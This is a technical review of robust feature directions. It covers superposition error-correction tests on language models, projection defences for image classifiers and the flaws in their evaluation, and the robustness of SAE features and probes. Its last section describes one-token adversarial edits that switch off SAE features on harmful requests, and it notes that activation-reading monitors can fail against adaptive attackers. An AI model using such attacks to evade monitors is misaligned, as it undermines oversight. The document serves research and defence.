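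In a deep network, each layer's errors feed into the next and can grow exponentially. If an error of 0.05 doubled at every layer, it would reach 0.8 after four layers, and "on" and "off" would be hard to tell apart. Hänni and colleagues therefore add a correction layer after every computing layer, so half the layers only pass on the same features with much less interference. The network then needs to be only about 100 times as wide to handle 1,000 times as many features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

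Hänni and colleagues conclude that networks computing in superposition should be able to correct small perturbations of their activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use this theory to make a more specific prediction, which they call feature-specific error correction. A real signal is a large change along one feature's direction, while interference consists of small changes along many. A network that preserves signals and suppresses interference will therefore be less sensitive to perturbations along generic directions than along feature directions.

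A layer that filters out small readings can pass a push along one feature's direction but remove an equally long push between two features. Suppose the layer sets any feature's reading to zero if it is below 0.3 and leaves larger readings alone. A push of length 0.4 along one feature's direction gives a reading of 0.4, which passes through. A push of the same length midway between two features at right angles gives each a reading of about 0.28, so the layer removes both.

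The theory shows that a network with correction layers can do the task, but not that every network doing the task must have them, so it doesn't prove that real networks work this way. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that Hänni and colleagues proved no lower bounds, so a smaller network might be enough. Hänni and colleagues also assume that each feature is either on or off, and rarely on, and they acknowledge that real features may meet neither condition.

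Some evidence suggests that training can produce computation in superposition in very small networks. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes networks with 100 features and fewer neurons than features. When the training loss raised errors to a power above 2, which penalizes large errors heavily, the remaining error was low and spread evenly over all the features. A network that computed only some features correctly would instead have large errors on the others. Language models are trained with a different loss, so this result may not apply to them.

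### Why sensitive features can still have stable readings

Under this prediction, the directions that carry meaning are less robust than the others. This is compatible with the search for robust directions in image classifiers, which concerns stable readings rather than sensitivity.

If a direction represents French text, a few spelling mistakes in an English prompt should barely change the reading along it. A prompt in French should change the reading, and the later layers should respond. A good feature direction therefore has a stable reading and high sensitivity.

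Error correction might even help against the attacks that Gorton and Lewis describe, which activate many features slightly. A filter would remove these small shifts unless their sum along some feature exceeded its threshold. The June experiment doesn't test this, since it perturbs activations directly rather than altering the text.

### How the test works

The test compares two pure directions with mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take a pair of candidate feature directions, remove any component along the original activation, and make them perpendicular to each other. Calling the results d₁ and d₂, a mixture is:

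d(φ) = cos(φ) · d₁ + sin(φ) · d₂

The mixture d(φ) is purely d₁ at φ = 0°, equal parts d₁ and d₂ at 45°, and purely d₂ at 90°. For each φ, they rotate the activation towards d(φ), keeping its length constant, until the response crosses the pair's threshold. The rotation at that point is the plateau-breaking angle, α(φ).

The main experiment rotates activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measures the ℓ2 distance between the altered and original activations at the second-to-last layer. The response is the median of this distance over 30 five-token prompts. A typical pair of feature directions is one for wealth and one for gender.

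To summarize the angles, they assume that the response to a movement v of the activation has this form:

R(v) = F(w₁|f₁ · v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂ · v|ᵖ + …)

Here each fᵢ is a feature direction, wᵢ sets how sensitive the model is to that direction, and F turns the sum into a response. The exponent p determines how much an effect weakens when a movement is split among several features.

A rotation by α towards d(φ) moves the activation along d₁ in proportion to sin α · cos φ, and along d₂ in proportion to sin α · sin φ. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions, the response crosses the threshold when:

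(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

The function F, the threshold and the length of the activation all cancel, so p can be estimated from the angles alone. Plotting the two terms in brackets against each other gives a curve called a superellipse, which is a circular arc when p = 2 and bulges outwards towards the corner of a square as p increases. For wealth and gender, the best fit was p = 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2% from the curve.

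The bulge means that a mixture has to be pushed further than a pure direction. If both pure directions break the plateau at the same angle, the sine of the angle for an even mixture is larger by a factor of:

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

This factor is 1 at p = 2, so the even mixture needs no more of a push than a pure direction. At p = 2.42, the average for contrastive directions, the factor is about 1.06, so the mixture must be pushed 6% further. As p grows without limit, the factor approaches √2, which is 41% further. If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30°, the even mixture breaks it at 30° when p = 2, at about 32° when p = 2.42, and at 45° in the limit.

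### Why p = 2 cannot favour every feature

When p = 2, the sum inside F is a quadratic form:

w₁(f₁ · v)² + w₂(f₂ · v)² + … = vᵀAv

where A is the sum of the matrices wᵢfᵢfᵢᵀ. However many features go into it, A has only d rows and columns, where d is the dimension of the feature space. It therefore has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and a quadratic form cannot make more than d separate directions stand out from all the others. Superposition involves more features than that.

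The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with equal weights and 60° between neighbouring directions. A push of length 1 along one feature gives 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. The same push halfway between two features gives 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.5. The sum is 1.5 in every other direction too, so the response can't be used to determine where the features are.

Even without superposition, a mixture of features can score higher than one of those features alone under a quadratic form. For example, if two perpendicular features have weights of 4 and 1, an even mixture scores 2.5, while the weaker feature scores 1. To avoid mistaking this for a real difference, the test divides each component by its direction's breaking point.

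The methods based on derivatives have the same limit. Squared local sensitivity is uᵀJᵀJu, which is a quadratic form regardless of how the network responds to larger movements. Measuring the effects of tiny movements, however accurately, therefore cannot show that a model favours more directions than it has dimensions. Showing that requires movements large enough to leave the plateau.

An exponent above 2 removes this limit but doesn't guarantee that features are more effective than their mixtures. With three features in two dimensions and p = 3, the sum is 1.25 along a feature and 1.30 halfway between two, so the features are slightly less effective. At p = 6, the sum is 1.03 along a feature and 0.84 halfway, so the features are more effective. Features overlap much less in a space with thousands of dimensions, but this example shows that the effect of p depends on how crowded the features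 are.

### Which directions the test compared

The contrastive directions come from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 of them. Fourteen represent concepts such as honesty, tense and sentiment, ten represent natural languages, and nine represent programming languages. Of the 528 possible pairs, they kept the 318 whose directions overlapped by less than 0.1, because making two strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would change what they represent. The natural-language directions are especially likely to overlap because they all start from the same English prompts.

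The experiments also included the 33 most active directions from an SAE and directions from MELBO ("mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors"), a method that Mack and Turner introduced in 2024. MELBO searches for a vector of fixed length that, when added to the activations at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The search needs no labelled prompts, and some of the directions it finds change the model's text in recognizable ways when the added vector is large enough.

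If the push were tiny, MELBO would return the top eigenvector of JᵀJ, the most sensitive direction according to the derivatives. With a larger push, it can find directions whose effects appear only beyond the plateau.

The three sets of control directions were isotropic random directions, the leading principal directions of 10,000 activations, and the averaged differences between random pairs of activations. The last set was the strictest baseline from earlier.

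### Results

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal directions | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

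The last column follows from the mean exponents. Each of the three kinds of candidate feature has a higher mean exponent than any of the three controls. The comparison between contrastive directions and random differences is the most convincing, because their intervals are far apart and the two sets differ mainly in whether the prompts share a concept. The low exponent for principal directions suggests that large variance alone does not make the model treat a direction differently.

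The effect is small, though. A few pairs with high exponents raise the contrastive mean, and at the median exponent of 2.30 an even mixture needs only about 4.6% more push. The results also vary a lot between prompts. Contrastive directions had a larger effect than random ones for most prompts at every angle, but at some angles the majority was as low as 63%.

The MELBO result is weaker evidence than the other two. Its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the intervals of all three controls. MELBO also searches for peaks in the response, and directions around a peak produce a smaller response by definition, so an exponent above 2 partly results from the search. Contrastive directions and ordinary SAE directions come from methods that don't use the later layers, so their construction doesn't favour a high exponent.

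### Rotating the directions and changing the setup

If the exponent p depends on how closely a direction matches a feature, it should fall as the direction moves away from that feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 40 of the contrastive pairs and rotated both directions in each pair step by step towards random directions, repeating this with four sets of random targets. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. This makes it less likely that the result comes from a few unusual pairs or from how they fitted the curve.

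They then varied the experiment in several ways:

- They perturbed layers 5, 10 and 20 instead of layer 2, and measured the response at two earlier layers.
- They added a vector to the activation instead of rotating it, and changed the token position.
- They measured the response by KL divergence and by the angle between activations, and halved and doubled the threshold.
- They took the starting activations from English and Chinese Wikipedia and from computer code.
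- They repeated the test on five more models: Yi-1.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Aya-Expanse-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

The mean exponent for contrastive directions was between 2.24 and 2.63 in every case. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one model or choice of layer. However, the largest of the six models has nine billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. The SAE test covered only Gemma-2-9B.

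### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried the method on a small network with known features, designed by Dmitry Vaintrob. Its input is a list of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, with two set to 1, the rest set to 0, and random noise added to all of them. The network has to recover the clean list using 1,024 neurons, so it has 4, 8 or 16 features per neuron.

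The median exponent for the true feature directions was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest with 16 features per neuron. It fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away from the features, and had already fallen to between 2.3 and 2.6 at a cosine similarity of about 0.8. A language model's true features could therefore have exponents well above 2.3 if the contrastive directions only roughly match them. But the measurements would look the same if the contrastive directions were accurate and the model treated them only slightly differently from other directions.

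The toy network suppresses small inputs by design. Its neurons apply the function tanh³, which is close to x³ when x is small, so halving a small input cuts the output to about an eighth. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim drew the network's weights at random, then chose how many should be zero and adjusted two scaling factors, rather than training the weights by gradient descent. The experiment therefore confirms that the method detects this kind of error correction where it exists, but not that training produces it. The researchers also caution against reading much into the exact values.

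In one toy network with 8,192 features, pure directions broke the plateau at a push of 4.1 to 4.3, and an even mixture of two broke it at 4.70, close to the 4.68 that the formula gives for that network's fitted exponent of 2.91. For an even mixture of all 8,192 features, the formula predicts a push about four times as long as for a pure direction. Random directions, which mix all the features unevenly, needed a push of only 5.93, about 1.4 times as long. An exponent measured on pairs can therefore greatly overstate how well a network suppresses more general noise.

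### What else could explain the result

As the theory predicts, the model's response to the tested directions isn't simply quadratic. But an exponent above 2 is not direct evidence of superposition. A network with a separate dimension for every feature could also suppress each feature below a threshold, which would give a high exponent without any shared dimensions. The test covers 33 contrastive directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it cannot show that the model has more features than dimensions.

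Plateaus may instead come from a general robustness learned in training, or from later layers moving stray activations back to the region that real text produces. That region may be a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that under either explanation, the gap between candidate features and controls would show that the model treats the candidates differently.

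That reply is sound, but it doesn't establish what causes the gap. Pure directions might break the plateau sooner because they lead towards activations that the model produces for other text. The random differences rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which only the covariance matters. The steering examples are also some evidence against the explanation. Pushing Gemma-2-9B along both the wealth and gender directions produced a coherent sentence about a homeless woman, so at least some mixtures lead to activations that the model can use.

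Newer evidence gives some support to the idea that models return activations to familiar regions. In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues reported that layers usually lengthen the activations of real text, while synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance shrink at many layers. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth became closer to that of real activations. This looks like error correction, but it could happen without the model treating individual feature directions differently.

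Finlayson and colleagues also mapped how Llama responds to movement along directions from English to Chinese and from English to Greek. They found three regions where the layers' output changed slowly, each containing the activations of text in one of the three languages. A contrastive direction for a language may therefore break the plateau by crossing from one region to another, without any filter that acts on separate features. One could test this by measuring whether the distance to the boundary follows the superellipse for concepts that have no such regions.

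Finlayson and colleagues cite the June test as earlier evidence of stable regions, but they don't compare pure directions with mixtures or estimate p. As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of the exponents.

### Why the exponent does not find features by itself

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features by searching for directions that maximize p, which separates candidate features from controls and needs no labels. They tentatively concluded that this doesn't work, because the search finds directions with high exponents that don't otherwise behave like features. They believe an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. They describe these experiments as preliminary and have not published the details, so the failure could still be due to the search method.

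The exponent may be hard to interpret in language models. It belongs to a pair of directions, so a high value doesn't show which of the two is responsible. It also measures only the shape of the response, so any two directions that trigger separate sudden changes in later layers could give a high value, even if neither has a consistent meaning. A low value is ambiguous too, because in the toy network even moderate misalignment removed much of the effect.

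Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest running the same search on the toy network, where the right answers are known. If the search failed there too, the exponent would be the wrong thing to maximize. If it succeeded, the next step would be to find out what produces the misleading directions in language models.

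## Using robust directions to defend image classifiers

A projection defence keeps only the part of a network's input or activations that lies along the chosen directions. Shifts that an attack causes at right angles to those directions therefore have no effect. Attacks along the kept directions still work, so the defence depends on how stable the values along them are under perturbation.

### Folding the projection into the last layer

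RFI requires no extra computation at inference because the layer after the projection is also linear. If P is the projection matrix and z the penultimate activation vector, a class with weight vector w and constant b gets the score w · Pz + b. Since P is symmetric, this equals (Pw) · z + b. One can therefore compute Pw once for each class, replace w with it, and discard P.

Suppose an activation has components (2, 1, 3) along three principal directions, and a class has weights (0.5, 1, 8) along them. Dropping the third direction changes the activation to (2, 1, 0), which gives a score of 2 before adding the constant. Keeping the original activation and changing the weights to (0.5, 1, 0) gives the same score.

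Singh and colleagues timed a large image classifier, WideResNet-28-10, at 0.378 milliseconds per image without RFI and 0.376 with it. Two defences that adapt to each image as it arrives were slower. SODEF, which changes the model, took 0.73 milliseconds, and Anti-adv, which changes the image, took 2.97.

### Results with and without adversarial training

The main tests used ResNet-18, a fairly small classifier, on CIFAR-10 with K = 10. The attack was PGD with 40 steps and the usual limit of 8/255, aimed directly at the defended network. IAT, C&W and TRADES are variants of adversarial training with different loss functions.

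| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean with RFI | Robust accuracy | Robust with RFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.28% | 88.53% | 1.02% | 4.35% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 78.69% | 78.75% | 1.30% | 7.01% |
| PGD | 83.53% | 83.22% | 42.20% | 43.29% |
| IAT | 91.86% | 91.26% | 44.76% | 46.95% |
| C&W | 85.16% | 84.91% | 40.12% | 42.33% |
| TRADES | 81.22% | 80.68% | 51.93% | 53.50% |

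RFI does not protect an ordinary network. After the projection, the attack still fools the network on about 95% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. The defended network uses only the kept directions, so the values along those directions must be unstable. This is direct evidence that a large eigenvalue at the penultimate layer doesn't guarantee a stable value along its direction.

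The projection raises the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 1.1 to 2.2 points and lowers their clean accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Nearly all of these networks' robustness comes from the training. PGD training alone raises robust accuracy from about 1% to 42%, and the projection adds one more point.

Under an ℓ2 attack of 0.5, the ordinary network improves more, from 0.39% to 9.73%, while the adversarially trained ones gain between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

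### Stronger networks and AutoAttack

Singh and colleagues also applied RFI to classifiers that other groups had published on RobustBench, and tested them with AutoAttack. An AutoAttack score cannot be higher than the score under any one of its four attacks, so readers can check the published figures. The last column of this table gives each network's lowest score under any single attack, with RFI applied and K equal to the number of classes.

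| Data and base network | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with RFI | Lowest single attack with RFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carmon (2019) | 59.53% | 60.72% | 60.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom (2019) | 49.25% | 50.75% | 51.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Rice (2020) | 53.42% | 54.64% | 51.19% |
| CIFAR-10, Wang (2023) | 67.31% | 67.29% | 67.82% |
| CIFAR-100, Pang (2022) | 31.08% | 31.29% | 31.88% |
| CIFAR-100, Addepalli (2022) | 27.67% | 27.80% | 28.10% |
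| CIFAR-100, Rice (2020) | 18.95% | 19.23% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang (2023) | 38.83% | 39.10% | 39.68% |

Three of the eight AutoAttack scores with RFI are impossibly high, because they exceed the accuracy reported under just one of AutoAttack's attacks. One is for the paper's main example, the Carmon network, a WideResNet whose reported score rises from 59.53% to 60.72% with RFI. If the single-attack figure is right, the true score is at most 60.21%, so the gain is at most 0.7 points instead of 1.2. For the Rice network on CIFAR-100, the single-attack figure would mean that RFI made the network worse. For the Rice network on CIFAR-10, even the score without RFI is impossibly high, because one attack alone reduced accuracy to 50.12%.

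Of the five consistent rows, only the Engstrom network improves much, by 1.5 points. The other four change by −0.02 to +0.27 points, and 0.27 points is 27 images out of 10,000.

These base networks are no longer the strongest available. The Wang network scores 67.31% on CIFAR-10, about eight points below the leading classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which stops at 2024. RFI did not improve the Wang network's score at K = 10 and added only 0.2 points at the best K, so there is little reason to expect large gains on newer leading classifiers. All the tested networks are convolutional, and RFI's effect on transformers is unknown.

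On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues tested only a version that recomputes the directions from the test images. It gained between 0.2 and 0.7 points under each of the four attacks. They did not run the full AutoAttack there because of the computing time.

### How many directions to keep, and at which layer

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was highest at K = 10 for all four kinds of adversarial training. Singh and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse. If every activation equalled its class mean, the ten means would span at most ten dimensions, so the feature covariance would have at most ten nonzero eigenvalues.

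The explanation also implies that RFI can only make a difference where the collapse is incomplete and the class weight vectors still have a component outside the ten-dimensional space. In a fully collapsed network, the weight vectors line up with the class means, so they already lie in that space and projecting them onto it changes nothing.

For the RobustBench networks, the best values of K found in a search were between 15 and 35 on CIFAR-10 and between 100 and 150 on CIFAR-100. Using them instead of the default K raised the AutoAttack score by at most 0.6 points. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of images for choosing K, so these small gains may be overstated.

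Projecting an earlier layer lowered robust accuracy. When Singh and colleagues reduced the previous layer of the PGD-trained ResNet-18 from 512 channels to 10, robust accuracy fell from 42.20% to 36.06%. They don't report clean accuracy for this version, so the projection may simply have removed information that the later layers needed. Neural collapse is a property of the final features, so there is no reason to expect ten directions to be enough in earlier layers.

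Another way to get a low-dimensional final layer is to train one. Two ResNet-18 networks, one with an extra hidden layer of 10 neurons and the other with an extra hidden layer of 512, reached 42.43% and 42.73% robust accuracy after training on PGD attacks. RFI raised the wider network to 43.53%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The differences are about a percentage point, so this is weak evidence for choosing the directions after training.

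### Projecting the input onto principal components

The first projection defences worked on the image itself. In 2017, Bhagoji and colleagues projected images onto their leading principal components before classifying them, and reported that attackers then needed much larger perturbations. At about the same time, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images have unusually large components along some principal directions, so removing those directions looked like a way to remove the attack.

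Testing with random noise makes projection look like a better defence than it is. Projecting CIFAR-10 images onto their first 216 principal components removes about 93% of the squared length of random noise. But an attacker with an ℓ2 limit who knows about the projection can keep it from removing any of the perturbation by staying within the 216 remaining dimensions. The defence helps only if the classifier is less sensitive in those dimensions than it was along the removed directions.

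Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared ordinary principal components with sparse ones, in which only about 5% of the weights were nonzero. They kept 100 to 200 components of each kind and trained a small network on the resulting component values. On handwritten digits under a one-step ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse components and fell below 80% with ordinary ones. At size 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones.

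The ℓ∞ result makes sense because sparse directions have smaller reachable shifts under an ℓ∞ limit. A sparse component uses about 39 of a digit's 784 pixels, so its reachable shift is at least 4.5 times smaller than that of a component spread evenly over all 784, although real principal components are less evenly spread.

Steunou and colleagues also give an exact certificate for a linear classifier that uses the readings. If the rows of W are the components and u holds the classifier's weights, no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than this can change the answer:

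certified radius = distance of the score from zero / sum of the absolute values of Wᵀu

Sparse components don't guarantee a large radius, because a classifier that combines many of them can still put weight on every pixel. These pixel weights are the entries of Wᵀu.

Their argument for ℓ2 attacks is weaker. They claim that sparsity reduces the largest factor by which Wᵀ can lengthen a vector. But they define every component to have length one, and ordinary principal components are also orthogonal, so the factor for ordinary components is exactly 1, the lowest value possible for unit-length components. Sparse components need not be orthogonal, so their factor can only be equal or larger. This bound therefore cannot explain why sparse components did better under ℓ2 attacks in the experiments.

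The study is also small, covering only digits and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 with two classes, aeroplanes and frogs. It compares two projections with each other but not with a network that receives the whole image, so it doesn't show whether either projection is better than none. The gap between the projections was slight under Square, the gradient-free attack, and the researchers did not use AutoAttack or transfer attacks.

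### How to test a projection defence

Many defences have looked strong only because they were tested against weak attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images, some of them based on principal components, and designed attacks that evaded all ten. One detector relied on Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding that adversarial images have unusual principal components. Carlini and Wagner traced these components in adversarial digits to pixels near the border, which are black in almost every real digit, so the detector depended on a quirk of the dataset rather than a general property of attacks.

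A 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues found that most defences that adapt to each image weaken the attack without making the network more robust. Singh and colleagues cite this evaluation and report consistent results from their own AutoAttack tests. On the Carmon network, Anti-adv lowered robust accuracy from 59.53% to 58.70%, and SODEF lowered it to 57.23%.

A reasonable test of a projection defence has these steps:

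1. Attack the complete defended network, with gradients that pass through the projection. If the projection depends on the input, the gradients must include that dependence.
2. Make adversarial images on the original network and test them on the defended one, then do the reverse.
3. Add an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square, and run all of AutoAttack.
4. Count an image as broken if any attack succeeds. Averages for separate attacks are not enough, because the attacks may break different images.
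5. Increase the attack size until accuracy approaches zero. If it levels off first, the attack is failing.
6. Check that accuracy under attack is never higher than clean accuracy, since an attacker can always leave the image alone.
7. Project onto the same number of random directions, and onto the directions with the most variance. Otherwise there is no way to tell whether the choice of directions mattered.

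RFI passes some of these checks. Its projection is fixed, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through it with ordinary backpropagation. For the PGD-trained network, accuracy fell steadily as the attack grew, from 74.99% at 2/255 to 12.55% at 16/255, and RFI stayed 0.4 to 1.1 points ahead. However, the paper doesn't compare RFI with random directions.

The transfer results are harder to interpret. The table shows robust accuracy for the same PGD-trained network under four attacks at 8/255. For the last two rows, Singh and colleagues first applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's class scores by one number so that its predicted probabilities better match its accuracy.

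| Attack made on | Original network | Network with RFI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.20% | 46.02% |
| RFI version | 34.80% | 43.29% |
| Original, scores rescaled | 42.96% | 41.38% |
| RFI version, scores rescaled | 42.85% | 50.08% |

Images made to fool the RFI version fooled the original network more often than images made to fool the original. The direct attack on the original therefore missed many adversarial examples, and the 42.20% accuracy measured under it is too high. The C&W network is an extreme case, with about 40% accuracy under the direct attack and 3.92% under the attack made on its RFI version. Singh and colleagues take such results as a sign that RFI is the stronger model. The results also show that 40-step PGD was too weak to measure a difference of one or two points.

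The rescaled rows confirm this. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest, so it cannot change a network's true robust accuracy. It doesn't change RFI's ranking of directions either. Yet after rescaling, the RFI version's measured accuracy under direct attack rose from 43.29% to 50.08%. The paper reports gains of 4 to 9 points for rescaled networks, but they must come mostly from a less effective attack. Adversarial images made on the rescaled original cut the RFI version's accuracy to 41.38%, below the original's own 42.96%, and the same reversal occurred for the other three kinds of adversarial training.

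The lowest figures in the two columns, 34.80% and 41.38%, are upper limits on true robust accuracy, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of RFI. Running AutoAttack on these networks, counting the results image by image and including the transferred images, would give a much better estimate of that benefit.

A variant in the same paper shows that measured robust accuracy can rise even when the method should leave the network's outputs unchanged. Singh and colleagues computed the covariance from a single test image. With only one activation vector z, the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along z. Projecting z onto it gives back z, so the class scores should be identical to the original network's. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.04 points of the original for the four adversarially trained networks, but measured robust accuracy rose by 1.9 to 3.5 points, more than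 it did with ordinary RFI.

One possible cause is that the attack treated the projection as fixed, so its gradients would have missed every change at right angles to z. The algebra doesn't explain why the ordinary network's clean accuracy fell from 95.28% to 90.10%, so the implementation may have differed from the description. Ordinary RFI doesn't have this flaw, but the evaluation cannot establish its two-point gain, because it also showed a three-point gain from a defence that was inactive.

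Comparing accuracy under attack with clean accuracy is also useful for other kinds of defence. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defends CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method blurs an image and checks whether its features change much. If they do, it adjusts the original image's pixels to bring the features closer to those of the blurred version. It doesn't project features onto chosen directions, so its results are not evidence for or against projection. On two sets of scene photographs, average accuracy was 39.8% on clean images and 43.8% under a 50-step PGD attack. Since the attack reduced accuracy less than no attack would have, the second figure is a poor estimate of worst-case accuracy.

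### The cost of removing directions

Jetley and colleagues argue that this kind of defence, which removes vulnerable directions, reduces accuracy and leaves the remaining directions open to attack. They point to an earlier defence that switched off the neurons whose activations changed most under attack. It made the network more robust but less accurate.

Singh and colleagues don't discuss this objection, but a reply follows from their theory. If the most robust directions are also the most informative, a defender loses little by discarding the others. RFI might also avoid the problem because it removes directions from the final features, whereas Jetley and colleagues studied directions in the input.

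For the ordinary network, the results support Jetley and colleagues on both points. RFI lowered clean accuracy by 6.75 points and raised robust accuracy by 3.33 points, and the attack still succeeded on nearly every image. RFI would reduce the classifier's total mistakes only if attackers altered more than about two thirds of the images it receives.

The reply is stronger for adversarially trained networks. Clean accuracy fell in all four cases, consistent with the objection, but by no more than 0.6 points. If the measured gains are real, RFI is worth using on the PGD-trained network once about 22% of images are under attack. It would also lose only 0.1 to 0.35 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained, which is less than changing the training method would lose. Moving from IAT to TRADES gains 7.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 10.6 points of clean accuracy, or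 about 1.5 points lost for each point gained.

The projection lowers clean accuracy only slightly because adversarial training has already moved most of the useful information into a few directions. The discarded directions also seem to contribute little to the network's vulnerability. About half of the images that the PGD-trained network classifies correctly are still misclassified under attack after the projection, and these attacks work entirely through the directions that RFI selected as robust. To prevent them, a defender has to make the feature values along those directions more stable, which requires changing the earlier layers.

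## Using robust directions for probes, steering and safety training

Researchers use directions in language models to read what a model represents and to change what it does. A linear probe is a classifier that uses the reading along one learned direction to detect a property, such as whether a statement is false. Experimenters add a steering vector to the activations to make a behaviour more likely. A concept direction is any direction whose reading should track one concept, whether it comes from a probe, a contrast between prompts or an SAE.

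Probes, steering and safety training need different kinds of robustness. A probe's output should stay the same when a sentence is reworded. A steering vector needs later layers to respond to it in the same way on every input. Safety training often aims for low sensitivity instead, so that the model still refuses a harmful request when a perturbation pushes its activations towards compliance.

### Whether SAE features fire on similar texts

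People usually label an SAE feature by looking at texts that activate it. If these all mention watermelons, they call it the watermelon feature. The label may be right for those texts even if the feature doesn't activate on many other texts about watermelons.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens:

1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 short excerpts that activate the feature.
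2. Show the excerpts to another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The prompt contains no description of the feature, so a bad label cannot distort the test.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and record the share that activate the feature.

They call this share the feature's sensitivity. It concerns readings and not the model's output, so "firing rate" is a clearer name here.

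In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the tested features had high interpretability scores. Most of these fired on more than half of the ten new texts, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Chance cannot explain the 82, because if every feature had a true firing rate of 90% and the texts were independent, only about two of the 1,347 would fire on half or fewer.

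To test whether the new texts were poor imitations, human judges compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's original excerpts, without knowing which texts were generated. They rated 79% indistinguishable in kind from the excerpts, compared with 83% for real activating texts.

Larger SAEs had lower firing rates, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. Tian and colleagues describe one known cause, called absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" does not fire because a more specific one such as "algebra" has fired. The averages exclude features that were too rare or that failed to fire on their own shortened excerpts, which made up 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger.

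A feature's firing rate had almost no correlation (0.06) with how similar its direction was to its nearest neighbour's. Under the superposition account, overlapping directions should be easier to attack. This result is only weak evidence against that account, because similar texts are not attacks and the nearest neighbour is only one of many directions that can interfere.

### Changing one word

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how deliberate changes to the input affect SAE features in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They used SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B, and four sets of short texts, including harmful requests and news headlines. Each attack could replace or add only one token. They measured the overlap, which is the share of the most strongly active features that were the same before and after the change.

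On harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B, one chosen token reduced the overlap with the original text's features to roughly 20–30%. Attacks meant to imitate an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features. Attacks on single features could switch off about 90% of their targets.

Ordinary rewording reduced the overlap less. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap was 66% to 73%. The five most active features always stayed active, so the features that dropped out were probably weaker.

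Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the same models' activations to detect one broad concept per set of texts, such as whether a request was harmful. The attacks hardly affected these probes, raising the share of texts in which a probe missed the concept by 0 to 4.5 percentage points.

Thresholds may explain part of this difference. Many SAEs set a feature to zero when its reading is below a threshold. With a threshold of 3, a 9% drop in the reading, from 3.2 to 2.9, takes the feature from 3.2 to 0. A probe for a broad concept can also combine evidence from many features, so changes in a few of them matter less.

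Li and colleagues overinterpret the probe results when they take them as a sign that the attacks leave the model's own representations largely intact. Each probe reads one direction, and the activations can move a long way at right angles to it without changing the probe's output. The attacks also targeted the SAE features, not the probes. Monitors that read activations can fail against an attacker who adapts to them, so the probes' success against these attacks is not evidence that they are secure.

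### Truth probes on reworded statements

A probe can fail on altered text because the information now lies along a different direction, or because no direction separates the classes well any more. Training a new probe on the altered text can distinguish these cases, since the original probe fails in both and the new one should fail only in the second.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took the second approach with ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They altered four datasets of true and false statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. For each altered set, they trained new probes and measured the AUROC. They also recorded the probability each model assigned to the altered text, as a sign of how much the text differed from the training data.

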